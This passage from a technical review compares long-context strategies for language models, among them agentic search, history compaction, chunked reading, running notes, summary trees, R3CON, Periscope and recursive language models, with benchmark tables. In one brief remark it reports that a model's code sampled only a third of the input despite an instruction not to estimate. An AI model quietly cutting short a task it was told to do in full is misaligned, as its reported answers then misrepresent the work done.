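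AA-LCR gives a cleaner comparison, because its document sets fit into both models' windows and the token counts show that the baselines read them in full. Students wrote its 100 questions for Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models. Each question requires combining information from several documents in several steps. People working alone with the same documents typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt. With search, GPT-5.6 Sol improved by one point and Opus 4.5 by 19, far more than chance would normally produce on 100 questions.

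Some of the Opus 4.5 gain may come from extra reasoning. The model wrote fewer than 500 tokens per AA-LCR question without search and about 3,000 with it. On Loong, where search raised its score by about 9 points, it wrote about 190 tokens per question without search and about 4,200 with it. Models that read the input directly can write much more than that. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-LCR in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 69% and wrote 2.7 million tokens, or about 27,000 per question. Kimi K3 now leads the *AA-LCR v1.1* leaderboard with 88.7%, above the 84% that Opus 4.5 reached by searching, although scores on the revised test may not be strictly comparable.

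### Coding agents on larger collections

Cao and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can search and run its own programs. They ran it with GPT-5 and gave it the question and a path to the files, with no special instructions for long texts. Each score below comes from 200 randomly chosen questions.

| | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG, synthetic | OOLONG, real | LongBench v2 | Natural Questions |
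|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length, in tokens | 750 million | 536,000 | 385,000 | 188,000 | 3 trillion |
| Direct reading | – | 59.2 | 22.5 | 61.0 | – |
| RAG | 65.0 | 45.5 | 13.4 | 50.5 | 47.0 |
| Repeated embedding search | 72.5 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 59.0 | 49.0 |
| RLM | – | 64.4 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 55.3 |
| Codex | 88.5 | 71.8 | 33.7 | 61.5 | 56.0 |

The dashes for direct reading mean that the collection is too long for any model to take in. When GPT-5 received 100,000 tokens of randomly chosen documents instead, it scored 20.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 27.0% on Natural Questions, probably because it remembered some answers from training. For direct reading on the other tests, GPT-5 read texts above 200,000 tokens in overlapping windows of 200,000 tokens and then combined its answers.

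Both methods that search in several steps beat RAG on BrowseComp-Plus, which consists of multi-hop questions. Repeated search alone did badly on the counting questions in OOLONG. A model that could only search by embedding and open passages scored 31.4% on the synthetic part, far below direct reading, while Codex scored 71.8% because it could write programs that went through every entry.

In one run, the agent had to find which user had the most "contradiction" labels among 1,772 sentence pairs. The labels were not in the text, so it had to judge each pair itself. It wrote about 300 lines of code that looked for mismatched numbers and words such as "no", "not" and "never", then counted the results by user, without running any searches. This method covers the whole text, but it relies on crude rules about words instead of reading. In Harrow's shop entries, a rule that looks for "competitor"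 would miss a manager's note that a discount store had opened across the road.

On LongBench v2, the scores for Codex and direct reading differed by one question out of 200. Codex searched little and wrote almost no code. Documents of 188,000 tokens usually fit into GPT-5's window, and many of the questions depend more on understanding a text than on finding a line in it.

Adding a search engine did not reliably help. On BrowseComp-Plus, Codex's score fell from 88.5% to 84.0% when it could also use embedding search, and to 78.5% with BM25. In both cases it ran fewer searches of its own, 8 to 10 per question instead of 15. In a test on 100 of the questions, though, embedding search raised the score from 89% to 90%, so only the harm from BM25 looks consistent.

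Agents can open the right pages and still extract the data poorly. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) had agents turn clinical trial protocols, with a median length of 122 pages, into structured data, and logged which pages each agent opened. With one exception, the seven strongest agents opened at least 84.8% of the pages they needed on every task. But no agent scored above 67.4% on extracting the trials' endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures. On tables of scheduled visits, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 96.0% of the relevant pages and scored 54.7%, while GPT-6 Astra opened 84.8% and scored 86.8%. In the RAG formula, *R* was high and *a*₁ limited the scores.

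### When the search itself gets long

Each step adds the model's reasoning and the output of its command to the conversation. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, 100 steps fill a 200,000-token window, and the model is again reading a text as long as Harrow's three reports. Much of that text comes from searches that found nothing.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four large open-weight models on three sets of hard search questions. As the conversations got longer, accuracy dropped sharply, an effect often called "context rot". Models also increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting that it did not fit all the clues. This happened well before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of web questions that can take dozens of searches, Qwen3.5-397B ended 53.4% of its runs in one of these two ways and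 GLM-4.7 ended 58.2%.

Hard questions take longer, so lower accuracy in longer runs does not by itself prove that length does harm. But these endings were also common in failed runs on questions the same model usually got right. Xia and colleagues found that, among conversations of similar length, models gave up more often when more of the steps had gone badly. Among conversations with a similar share of bad steps, models gave up more often in the longer ones. Telling Qwen3.5 to keep searching, up to twice per run, lowered the rate only from 53.4% to 53.0%.

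Shortening the history worked much better. The table shows Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp with a limit of 100 turns.

| Treatment of the history | Correct (%) | Tool calls per question | Gave up, or wrong and unsure (%) | Ran out of turns or space (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 57.7 | 2.4 | 38.0 |
| Delete all search results but the last at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 40.8 | 19.4 | 17.0 |
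| Keep only the last three turns' results | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 4.2 |
| Keep the last three turns' results and summarize | 48.2 | 46.8 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Hand subtasks to helper agents that return summaries | 54.0 | 57.4 | 6.4 | 30.4 |

Summarizing nearly eliminated the runs that ended in doubt, but most of them became runs without an answer instead of correct answers. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points, while the share of runs without an answer rose by 38 points. The model made 2.7 times as many tool calls. Xia and colleagues conclude that shortening the history helps mainly by making the model search for longer. The gains were smaller where fewer runs had ended in doubt. Summarizing raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.5% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 56.2% to 56.8% on the third set.

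Having a token limit mattered more than its exact value. Accuracy was 46.6%, 45.2% and 45.0% when summarizing at 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, and these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The best method depended on the model. Helper agents were best for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, but for GLM-4.7 they were less accurate than plain summaries (44.0% compared with 49.0%).

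Another way to handle a long history is to run the model several times from scratch. Xia and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 eight times per BrowseComp question with its full history, discarded the runs that ended in doubt and took a majority vote among the rest. This scored 62.3%, against 52.7% for a vote among all eight. They tested only open-weight models, because commercial models usually hide their reasoning, and they caution that models may fail differently on other kinds of long task.

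### What compaction loses

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of compaction: deleting tokens by a fixed rule, writing a summary, and using a compression method the model learned in training. Three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, use summaries by default.

Any of these can discard something that the model needs later. *KVMem* (2026) puts the argument formally. If *C* is the compaction and two different histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ give the same result,

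$$C(H_1)=C(H_2),\qquad H_1\neq H_2,$$

then a model that has only the summary cannot answer a question whose answer differs between the two histories. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a model that tosses coins and later has to recall one particular toss. A 1,000-token summary that draws on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens can hold at most about 17,600 bits, so it cannot record 20,000 tosses.

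Real summaries fall far short of that limit because they're written for a reader who needs the gist. Exact figures, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). Olivier, an independent researcher, reports in *Preprint on LLM context compaction*, a forum post about his own preprint, that Claude models could recall only 0% to 7% of the facts from the compacted part of a 190,000-token conversation. A keyword search still found 82% to 93% of them, perhaps because the topic words had survived and the details had not. His results varied up to 14-fold between identical runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

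A good summary therefore has to anticipate what the model will need next, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out. Belcak and colleagues got the best results from summaries that read like a briefing for the remaining work. They prompted the model to include exact values with their locations in the files, failed approaches and the next steps. Harnesses can also keep the full record. Claude Code, for example, gives the model the location of the complete transcript, so the model can search it like any other file.

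When a model answers questions about documents, the original files remain available, so it can find a lost quotation by searching again. Its own intermediate results, such as a running count, are harder to recover unless it has saved them to a file.

The measured losses from compaction are mostly small for strong models. On FRAMES, a set of 824 multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, compaction lowered accuracy at all four limits that Belcak and colleagues tried, by 1.3 to 3.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5 to 3.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the conversations without compaction were shorter than about 14,000 tokens, so there was little context rot to reduce. Xia and colleagues probably saw gains from compaction because their searches ran much longer and often ended in doubt.

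Weaker models can lose far more accuracy when their history is compacted. Qwen 3 Coder Next solved 53.0% of a set of programming tasks with its full history but 3.6% with a 16,000-token limit, because its wordy steps left little room for progress between summaries. But compaction does not always hurt performance on programming tasks. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), a rule that cuts long commands and their outputs did as well as or better than keeping the full history.

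### Does any task need a long context?

Belcak and colleagues conclude that none of the tasks they tested needs a long context. They suggest that developers could train models with far smaller windows, which by their measurements would make each output token several times cheaper to generate. They concede that their evidence does not rule out tasks that need or benefit from a long context.

Their theoretical argument draws on Alan Turing's account of computation, in which a machine reads a limited amount at a time and has a finite number of internal states. But Turing's machine also has an unlimited tape to write on and never misreads a symbol. The argument shows that a short context can be enough for a system that reads and takes notes perfectly, but language models make mistakes in both.

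The seven long-input tests also leave out the kinds of question on which accuracy falls most as the input gets longer. RULER includes word counts and variable tracking, but a short program can do both. None of the tests requires judging each of thousands of entries, as OOLONG does, or working out the result of thousands of swaps, as StateBench does.

Harrow's question about new competitors requires a judgment about all 600 shop entries. A model that summarizes whenever its context reaches 12,000 tokens would need at least 16 summaries to read the 200,000 tokens, and would have to carry its count through each one. If each summary had a 2% chance of corrupting the count, the final count would be uncorrupted only 72% of the time, even if the model judged every entry correctly.

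## What is lost when a long text is split and processed piece by piece?

Fixed splitting keeps every model call short, so accuracy should depend little on the text's total length. This works best when one or two passages hold the answer. A system that read piece by piece and kept notes answered about 80% of such questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 71% at 3.5 million. Accuracy falls much faster when a question draws on every document, because small errors add up, fixed-size notes run out of room, and the model reads some passages separately from the ones needed to understand them.

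### Parallel pieces

The simplest method gives each piece and the question to a separate call, and a final call merges the partial answers. Split into 5,000-token pieces, Harrow's three annual reports need 40 calls. A fourth report would add 13 more, but no call would get longer, so each should be as accurate as before.

For a single-fact question, such as the rent of the Leeds warehouse in 2024, only one call has to find the answer. The others have to report that their piece doesn't contain it. If 2% of them return a wrong answer instead, such as the rent for 2023, the merging call receives about one false candidate from 40 pieces and eight from 400. The number of false candidates still grows with the text, but a short list of candidates is easier to check than 200,000 tokens.

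Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the losses into three parts. Splitting can break links between pieces, the calls on single pieces make mistakes, and so does the merging call. For each part they take the share of the score that survives, and multiply the shares:

$$\rho=\rho_{\text{links}}\times\rho_{\text{pieces}}\times\rho_{\text{merging}}$$

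If the shares are 95%, 90% and 95%, the system keeps 81% of the best possible score.

Poor instructions alone can make a model drop information needed to merge the answers from each piece. Suppose the question asks for the second-smallest number in a list, and one piece contains 2 and 9 while the other contains 4 and 8. The right answer is 4. If each call returns only the second-smallest number in its own piece, the merging call receives 9 and 8 and can't recover the 4. Each call has to return its two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues had another model rewrite the instructions in this way, which raised scores on number-finding and on questions about long documents.

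One study tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on 128,000-token texts cut into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference when models looked up values by key. It generally beat reading the whole text at once on number-finding, document questions and summaries. It did worse when models had to name a masked character in a script, because the clues run through the whole dialogue. On one set of questions, the best piece size ranged from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens depending on the model. Overlapping neighboring pieces by 1,000 tokens had little effect.

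Xu and colleagues also argue mathematically that, beyond some length, splitting a text gives better answers than reading it directly, even with a weaker model. They write the loss as −log *ρ* and assume that it grows faster than linearly with text length for direct reading, while each extra piece of a split text adds at most a fixed amount. The first assumption fails for simple lookups by leading models, since Yen and colleagues found that these models were almost perfect at such lookups at 512,000 tokens. The second still allows large losses, because if each piece adds a fixed loss, accuracy shrinks exponentially with the number of pieces.

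### How small errors add up

Suppose a model judges each record correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Over 500 records it makes five errors on average, and the chance that it judges all 500 correctly is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

| Records | Average errors at 99% | Chance that all are right at 99% | Chance that all are right at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one Harrow report) | 2 | 13% | 82% |
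| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 600 (three reports) | 6 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 800 (four reports) | 8 | 0.03% | 45% |

These errors matter little for some questions. Suppose 120 of Harrow's 600 shop entries blame a new competitor. A model that misjudges 1% of entries misses about 1.2 of the 120 and wrongly adds about 4.8 of the other 480, so its count averages 123.6. The count is exactly right about 6% of the time, but it is within 5% of the truth about 88% of the time. For someone who wants to know whether competition is a common problem, 124 is as useful as 120. The average error stays at about 3% of the count as the number of entries grows.

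Errors affect a list of the shops more. Its F1 score would average about 97.5%, but the whole list would be correct only 0.2% of the time. A single mistake can give the wrong answer to a question about extremes. If the model misreads one shop's loss of £400,000 as £400 million, it will name that shop when asked "Which shop lost the most?", even if it reads the other 599 correctly.

Judging each record three times and taking the majority would cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%, which would give an 86% chance that all 500 records are right. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, and a model that misunderstands an ambiguous entry will often misunderstand it the same way again.

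### Running notes

With running notes, the model can use what it learned from earlier pieces. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to read this way. At each step the model receives the question, its notes of up to 1,024 tokens and the next 5,000 tokens of text, then writes new notes to replace the old ones. After the last piece it answers from the notes alone. The context window never needs to exceed about 8,000 tokens.

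Running notes help with the question about the debt of the company that bought Harrow's subsidiary. Suppose only the 2024 report names the buyer, Calder, and the 2025 report gives Calder's debt. If the reports are processed in parallel, a model reading the 2025 report has no reason to mention that debt, because it doesn't know Calder was the buyer. A model that reads the reports in order and keeps notes already has the name when it reaches the debt. If it read them in reverse order, it would have to note every company's debt in case one of them mattered later.

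Yu and colleagues tested models on multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages padded with distractors. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter MemAgent with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, which read the text directly in its million-token window.

| Accuracy (%) | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 224,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 80.5 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
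| Direct reading | 60.2 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | – |

At 3.5 million tokens, the model rewrites its notes about 700 times. If lost facts caused the whole decline in accuracy, it dropped a needed fact only about once in 5,000 rewrites. This rate is rough. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions at each length and a margin of error of about four points. Putting one key fact at the very start of the text and the other at the very end did not lower accuracy.

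Training accounts for much of this. Yu and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct final answers, so the models had to learn which details to keep. Without that training, models that followed the same procedure were more accurate than models that read the text directly, but they still lost a lot of accuracy as the text grew.

These questions need only a few facts, which fit easily into 1,024 tokens. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests questions that draw on whole collections of documents about companies, universities and real estate. One asks for all companies whose basic earnings per share exceed their diluted earnings per share. The researchers computed the correct answers by querying a database of figures from every document, but gave the tested systems only the original documents. All scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

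| Accuracy (%) | 92,500 tokens on average | 905,000 | 3.7 million | 7.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 80.2 | 50.7 | – | – |
| Running notes | 67.6 | 45.0 | 22.1 | 11.1 |
| RAG | 55.9 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Running notes did worse than direct reading at both lengths that fit into Gemini's window, and they lost 56 points between the smallest and largest collections. Gemini had no special training in taking notes, but the questions are also much more demanding. Every document in CorpusQA has at least about 10,000 tokens, so the largest collections can contain more than 700 documents. With MemAgent's limit of 1,024 tokens, notes on that many documents would have fewer than two tokens for each. A running count fits in the notes at any length, but a list of matching companies grows with the collection.

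A single pass can fail on some questions even when the notes are long. Lu and colleagues give the example of asking which universities, among those that admit fewer than half of their applicants, have a graduation rate more than 15 points above the group's average. The average is unknown until the last document has been read, so the notes would have to keep every university's rate until then. Reading the collection a second time would solve this problem.

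ReadAgent, a 2024 system described in *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026), keeps notes on every page instead of overwriting them. A model divides the text into pages at natural breaks and writes a short gist of each. To answer a question, it reads all the gists and chooses a few pages to reopen in full. It can therefore still find a detail missing from a gist if the gist leads it to reopen that page. But the total length of the gists grows with the text. At the original settings of about 600 words per page and 128 tokens per gist, Harrow's three reports would produce about 32,000 tokens of gists, and a text of 10 million tokens about 1.6 million.

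### Stopping before the end

A model that stops reading once it has the answer rewrites its notes fewer times and uses fewer tokens. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule that needs no training. After each 24,000-character piece, the model answers the question from its current notes in a separate call. It stops reading when it assigns its answer a probability of at least 99.5% and the answer has barely changed over the last few pieces. The second condition guards against brief confidence in a wrong answer.

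On LongBench v2, Qwen3.5-397B scored 54.1% with this rule and 53.5% when it read everything, a difference of three questions out of 503. The rule halved its token use. With Kimi K2.5, the same settings saved only 3% of tokens. A looser threshold saved 49% and scored slightly higher, but the researchers picked it after seeing the scores. On multi-hop Wikipedia questions, Qwen3.5 lost 0.8 points and saved 16% of tokens.

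The main risk is stopping too soon. Alyobi and colleagues measured this on needle tests, where they knew which piece held the answer. Across five models, the stopping rule ended reading before that piece in 0% to 12% of cases. Deciding when to stop by asking the models how sure they were that their notes were sufficient did much worse, ending too early in 8.4% to 45.6% of cases.

Needle tests have no later passage that changes the answer, so they don't measure the errors a model makes by stopping too early. For example, if Harrow's 2025 report corrected the 2024 rent, a model that stopped after the 2024 report would confidently give the uncorrected figure.

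### Trees of summaries

RAPTOR, another system from 2024, builds a tree of summaries before anyone asks a question. As Theologitis and colleagues explain, it cuts the text into pieces, groups pieces with similar content and has a model summarize each group. It then does the same with the summaries. To answer a question, it searches all levels at once, from the original pieces to the broadest summaries, and passes the best matches to a model.

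Summarizing in a tree rewrites a fact far fewer times than keeping running notes does. The table assumes pieces of 5,000 tokens and groups of 20 pieces or summaries.

| Length of text | Pieces | Rewrites of a fact from the first piece, parallel | Running notes | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 40 | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 million | 200 | 1 | 200 | 2 |
| 3.5 million | 700 | 1 | 700 | 3 |

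If each rewrite had a 1% chance of losing a given fact, the fact would survive in running notes 67% of the time over 200,000 tokens and 13% of the time over a million. With a tree, it would survive 98% of the time at both lengths. Processing the pieces in parallel does best by this measure, but the input to the merging call eventually becomes too long. If each of 700 pieces produces a 500-token report, the merging call receives 350,000 tokens.

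The weakness of a summary tree is how much detail each round of summarizing removes. Theologitis and colleagues ran RAPTOR with groups of up to 40,000 tokens and summaries of 400, which reduces the largest groups to 1% of their length. At that rate, a Harrow shop entry of about 325 tokens would get about three tokens in the first level of summaries, too few to record why sales fell. The summaries are also written before the question is asked, so they can't favor the details that matter to it, though the same tree can be used for every later question.

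### Clues that depend on another document

Theologitis and colleagues turned Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, which consists of diaries, letters, newspaper cuttings and a ship's log, into 46 separate documents totaling 220,000 tokens. They asked how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. The answer is 13, including all nine people aboard the ship. Only two documents read together show that the captain died. In his last log entry, he plans to tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper reports that the ship arrived with an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm.

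StructRAG, which converts each document separately into a table or another structure, missed the captain's death. Its table for the log ended with him alive and left out his plan. Its table for the newspaper listed an unnamed dead seaman. MemAgent noted the crew's disappearances in its second step, described them as unexplained in its nineteenth, and had dropped them by its last. A recursive language model (RLM) counted eight deaths aboard because it processed the log in a separate call that did not include the newspaper.

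Theologitis and colleagues built a system called R3CON to make such connections. A model first summarizes every document with respect to the question. It then rereads each document alongside the other documents' summaries, so it can recognize the corpse as the captain. Next, the model designs a table for the question and fills it in from each original document, again using all the summaries. Finally, it writes code to work out the answer. R3CON found all 13 victims. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

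They also compared R3CON with nine other systems on CorpusQA and Loong. Except for MemAgent, all the systems in the table used Qwen3.5-35B.

| System | How it handles the text | CorpusQA (%) | Loong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3CON | Rereads documents, then fills in a table | 70.6 | 37.4 |
| StructRAG | Structures each document separately | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| ReadAgent | Keeps a gist of every page | 37.2 | 24.5 |
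| RLM | Writes code and calls models on parts | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| CodeAgent | Writes code to examine the documents | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| RAPTOR | Searches a tree of summaries | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| HippoRAG2 | Searches a network of names and relations | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| A-RAG | Searches repeatedly with three tools | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| LinearRAG | Searches a network of names and passages | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| MemAgent | Rewrites its notes after each piece | 7.9 | 13.6 |

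R3CON beat the strongest competitor by 19.9 points on CorpusQA and 8.4 on Loong, and both gaps are too large to be due to chance. On Loong, it led by about 2 points on finding single facts and 9 on following chains of evidence.

Theologitis and colleagues were testing their own method, and some of the comparisons are weak. MemAgent ran on its original 14-billion-parameter model, which is based on the older Qwen2.5. In Lu and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.0% on the million-token CorpusQA questions using the same note-taking procedure, so MemAgent's 7.9% mostly reflects its model. To keep costs down, Theologitis and colleagues also ran RAPTOR with pieces 20 times their usual size and, on CorpusQA, ReadAgent with pages ten times as long. None of the nine systems read the whole text directly. Claude Code, a stronger coding agent, scored 70% on CorpusQA with Claude Sonnet 5, almost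 the same as R3CON, but cost 3.7 times as much.

It is also unclear where R3CON's advantage comes from. Removing the question-focused summaries lowered its CorpusQA score to 52.6%, and removing the table lowered it to 63.2%. But one round of summaries, in which the model reads each document without the others, worked about as well as two, so rereading may add little. Most of the advantage may come from having all the summaries in view while filling in the table.

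R3CON's results don't show how its accuracy changes with length, because the evaluation used only CorpusQA's million-token collections and combined Loong's three size groups, which run from 50,000 to 250,000 tokens, into one score. R3CON's summaries come to about 1% of the input. For a collection of 10 million tokens, they would add roughly 80,000 tokens to every call that reads a document, bringing back the problem of long input.

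### Reading every passage twice

*Periscope* (Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to connecting distant passages. It cuts the text into *N* chunks of *c* tokens and arranges them in a square grid with *K* = √*N* rows and columns. Each row is a local span of neighboring chunks, and each column is a strided span of every *K*th chunk across the text. The model reads each row and each column in a separate call, so it reads every chunk twice, once with neighboring chunks and once with distant ones.

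Harrow's reports would make 400 chunks of 500 tokens, arranged in a 20 by 20 grid. Each of the 40 calls would read one row or one column, or 10,000 tokens. Chunk 47, for example, would appear in the third row with the rest of chunks 41 to 60, and in the seventh column with chunks 7, 27, 67 and so on.

In every call, the model answers the same multiple-choice question, with "Unsure" as an extra option. Each answer's score is how much more probable it is than "Unsure" under the model, and its final score is its best row score plus its best column score. A chunk whose row and column both support an answer probably contains the evidence for it. In a second version, the model reads the *K* most promising chunks together and answers from those.

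A row has to fit into the model's context window of *W* tokens, which sets the longest text the method can handle:

$$Kc\le W\quad\Rightarrow\quad K^2c\le\frac{W^2}{c}$$

With 500-token chunks, a 32,000-token window can cover about 2 million tokens of text, and a 128,000-token window about 33 million. The length of each call grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text 100 times as long needs calls ten times as long.

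The table shows LongBench v2 scores for Qwen3.5-27B. Direct reading used a window of 262,000 tokens and dropped whatever came after it.

| Accuracy (%) | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000–64,000 | 64,000–131,000 | 131,000–262,000 | 262,000–1 million | Over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 56.8 | 56.3 | 49.1 | 58.1 | 64.2 | 51.5 |
| Periscope, grid scores only | 53.2 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 48.6 | 58.2 | 60.6 |
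| Periscope, reading chosen chunks | 54.1 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

Periscope's accuracy doesn't fall steadily with length, but direct reading scored higher overall, at 55.9% against 52.7% for both versions of Periscope. Periscope led on texts of more than a million tokens, where direct reading missed most of the input, but that group has only 33 questions, so the lead amounts to two or three of them. The evidence is stronger for questions about whole novels. On the 150 novels that did not fit into a 131,000-token window, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% with the chosen chunks and 70.0% when it read only the part that fit. On the 79 novels that did fit, it scored 78.5% with the chosen chunks and 82.3% with direct reading.

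On LongBench v2, adding the columns to the rows raised the score by only 0.8 points, less than the design suggests, although the columns helped more in a test of ranking documents by relevance. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), a follow-up, also reports higher accuracy with local spans (79.0%) than with strided ones (69.9%) on a Qwen model, but it only approximates the strided spans.

Eltahir and colleagues also tested Chain of Agents, which passes running notes from piece to piece, using Qwen3.5-4B and the same rows of text. It scored 32.0% on LongBench v2, against 41.9% for Periscope with chosen chunks. The model had not been trained to take notes, and Yu and colleagues had found such training important.

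Periscope did worst on questions about several documents, where reading the chosen chunks scored 6 to 9 points below direct reading. Its scoring rule favors answers that one span strongly supports, so it suits questions that a single passage can answer. No single span would support Harrow's count of shops that blame a new competitor, because each would contain only a few of the 120 complaints.

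## How do recursive language models perform as the input grows?

A recursive language model (RLM) usually loses accuracy more slowly as the input grows than the same model reading the whole text, and the gap is widest on questions that depend on most of the text. On counting questions about texts of 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44% when it read them directly and 56% as an RLM. On questions that ask for long lists of pairs, it scored 0.1% directly and 58% as an RLM, although ordinary code accounts for much of that gain. For simple lookups in a text that fits the context window, the method does not help and can make results worse.

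The published numbers come from three stages of the same project. Alex Zhang introduced RLMs in an October 2025 blog post, according to the AI company Prime Intellect. The first version of the paper followed in December 2025, and a May 2026 revision added longer inputs, deeper recursion and comparisons with coding agents. The figures below come from that revision unless otherwise dated.

### The algorithm

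In an RLM, a root model writes code that sends slices of the text to another model in sub-calls. In the GPT-5 experiments, GPT-5 was the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls.

```
store the text in a variable in a Python session
add a function that calls a model on any string
history = [length and opening characters of the text]
repeat:
    code = root_model(history)
    output = run(code)
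    history = history + code + [length and opening characters of output]
    if the variable Final has a value:
        return Final
```

Long results stay in variables, so the root model's history stays short. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's 272,000-token input window fits 136 turns, and each turn can start any number of sub-calls.

Zhang and colleagues argue that many coding agents resemble recursive language models (RLMs) but lack an important feature. Some put the text in the prompt, so it can't exceed the context window. Most have to write out the final answer, whereas an RLM can return a variable of any length. Many also have to write out each task they give another model, while an RLM can put the sub-call inside a loop and start 600 calls with a few lines of code.

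The maximum recursion depth sets what a sub-call can do. At depth 0, the root model can run code but can't make sub-calls. At depth 1, a sub-call is a single ordinary model call. At depth 2 or more, a sub-call can be a complete RLM with its own Python session and sub-calls.

### A counting question, step by step

To count the Harrow shop entries that blame a new competitor, the root model might first print 1,000 characters and find that every entry starts with a shop number. It could then split the text at those numbers into 600 entries and loop over them in batches of 20. Each of the 30 sub-calls would receive about 6,500 tokens and return "yes" or "no" for each entry. The code would count the "yes" answers and store the total in Final. The root model would have read only a few thousand of the 200,000 tokens.

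Zhang and colleagues show a real run of this kind, with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B as the root. The input listed 3,182 general-knowledge questions without labeling their types. The model had to determine whether questions about descriptions and abstract concepts were more common than questions with numeric answers. It split the input into lines, looked at the first ten, and wrote a function that asked a model to classify a batch of questions. It then ran the function on batches of 30 and kept two running counts. One step of the run made 382 model calls, and the whole run cost $0.38.

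The answer, "less common", was correct, but the loop in the published code stops after 1,000 questions, less than a third of the input, even though the model was instructed not to estimate. A sample is often enough to tell which of two labels is more common, but it would not give the exact number of Harrow shops.

### Constant, linear and quadratic work

Zhang and colleagues expect the benefit of an RLM to depend on how the work needed to answer a question grows with the input, so they chose three tests with different rates of growth. S-NIAH, taken from RULER, has 50 questions that each ask for one planted phrase or number, so the work stays constant. The OOLONG questions need a judgment about nearly every entry, so the work grows linearly. For quadratic growth, they wrote OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 questions about the same entries. One asks for every pair of users who have both submitted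 at least one question about a place or a number. The answer has to list the pairs because a program could calculate how many there are without forming any of them.

The December 2025 version of the paper reports results for GPT-5 and its depth-1 RLM on all three tests at a series of lengths from 2¹³ to 2¹⁸ tokens (8,192 to 262,144). The revised graph extends to 2²⁰ (1,048,576), about four times what GPT-5 can take in directly.

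| Test | Growth of the work | Direct reading | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | Constant | Near 100% at lengths that fit | Near 100% |
| OOLONG | Linear | 44.0% at 131,000 tokens | 56.0% at 131,000 tokens |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Quadratic | 0.1% at 32,000 tokens | 58.0% at 32,000 tokens, about 50% at 1 million |

The last figure comes from *Context As An External Variable*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Accuracy fell from 58% to about 50% over five doublings of the input, which is less than two points per doubling. Each length has only 20 questions, though, so the true slope could be noticeably steeper or flatter.

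Direct reading scored slightly higher than the recursive language model (RLM) on short inputs, but the RLM was consistently ahead beyond about 16,000 (2¹⁴) tokens. An RLM could in principle match direct reading at any length by passing the whole text to one sub-call, so its lower scores on short inputs come from poor choices by the root model.

On OOLONG-Pairs, the work done by language models can grow linearly with the input even though the number of pairs grows quadratically. In a published run on 787 entries, Qwen3-Coder had models label each entry once, in batches of 100. Ordinary code then found 131 users who met the condition and used a double loop to turn them into 8,515 pairs, which took very little compute. Finding the Harrow shops that gave the same reason for their losses would work the same way, with 600 judgments and a matching step.

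Finding which managers' explanations contradict each other would be harder. If a model has to read both entries in each pair to decide, 600 entries make about 180,000 pairs of 650 tokens each, or about 117 million tokens. None of the three tests measures how an RLM handles this kind of pairwise comparison.

Listing pairs also magnifies mistakes. If a model finds 90% of the right users and no wrong ones, it recovers only 81% of the pairs. A score of 58% on OOLONG-Pairs may therefore reflect fairly accurate labels.

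### Comparison with other methods

The main experiment adds two tests with longer inputs. The code questions from LongBench v2 cover repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. For BrowseComp-Plus, Zhang and colleagues took 150 multi-hop questions and supplied each with 1,000 documents, always including those with the evidence. Each collection has 6 to 11 million tokens. The table gives scores in percent, with GPT-5 as the main model throughout.

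| Method | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
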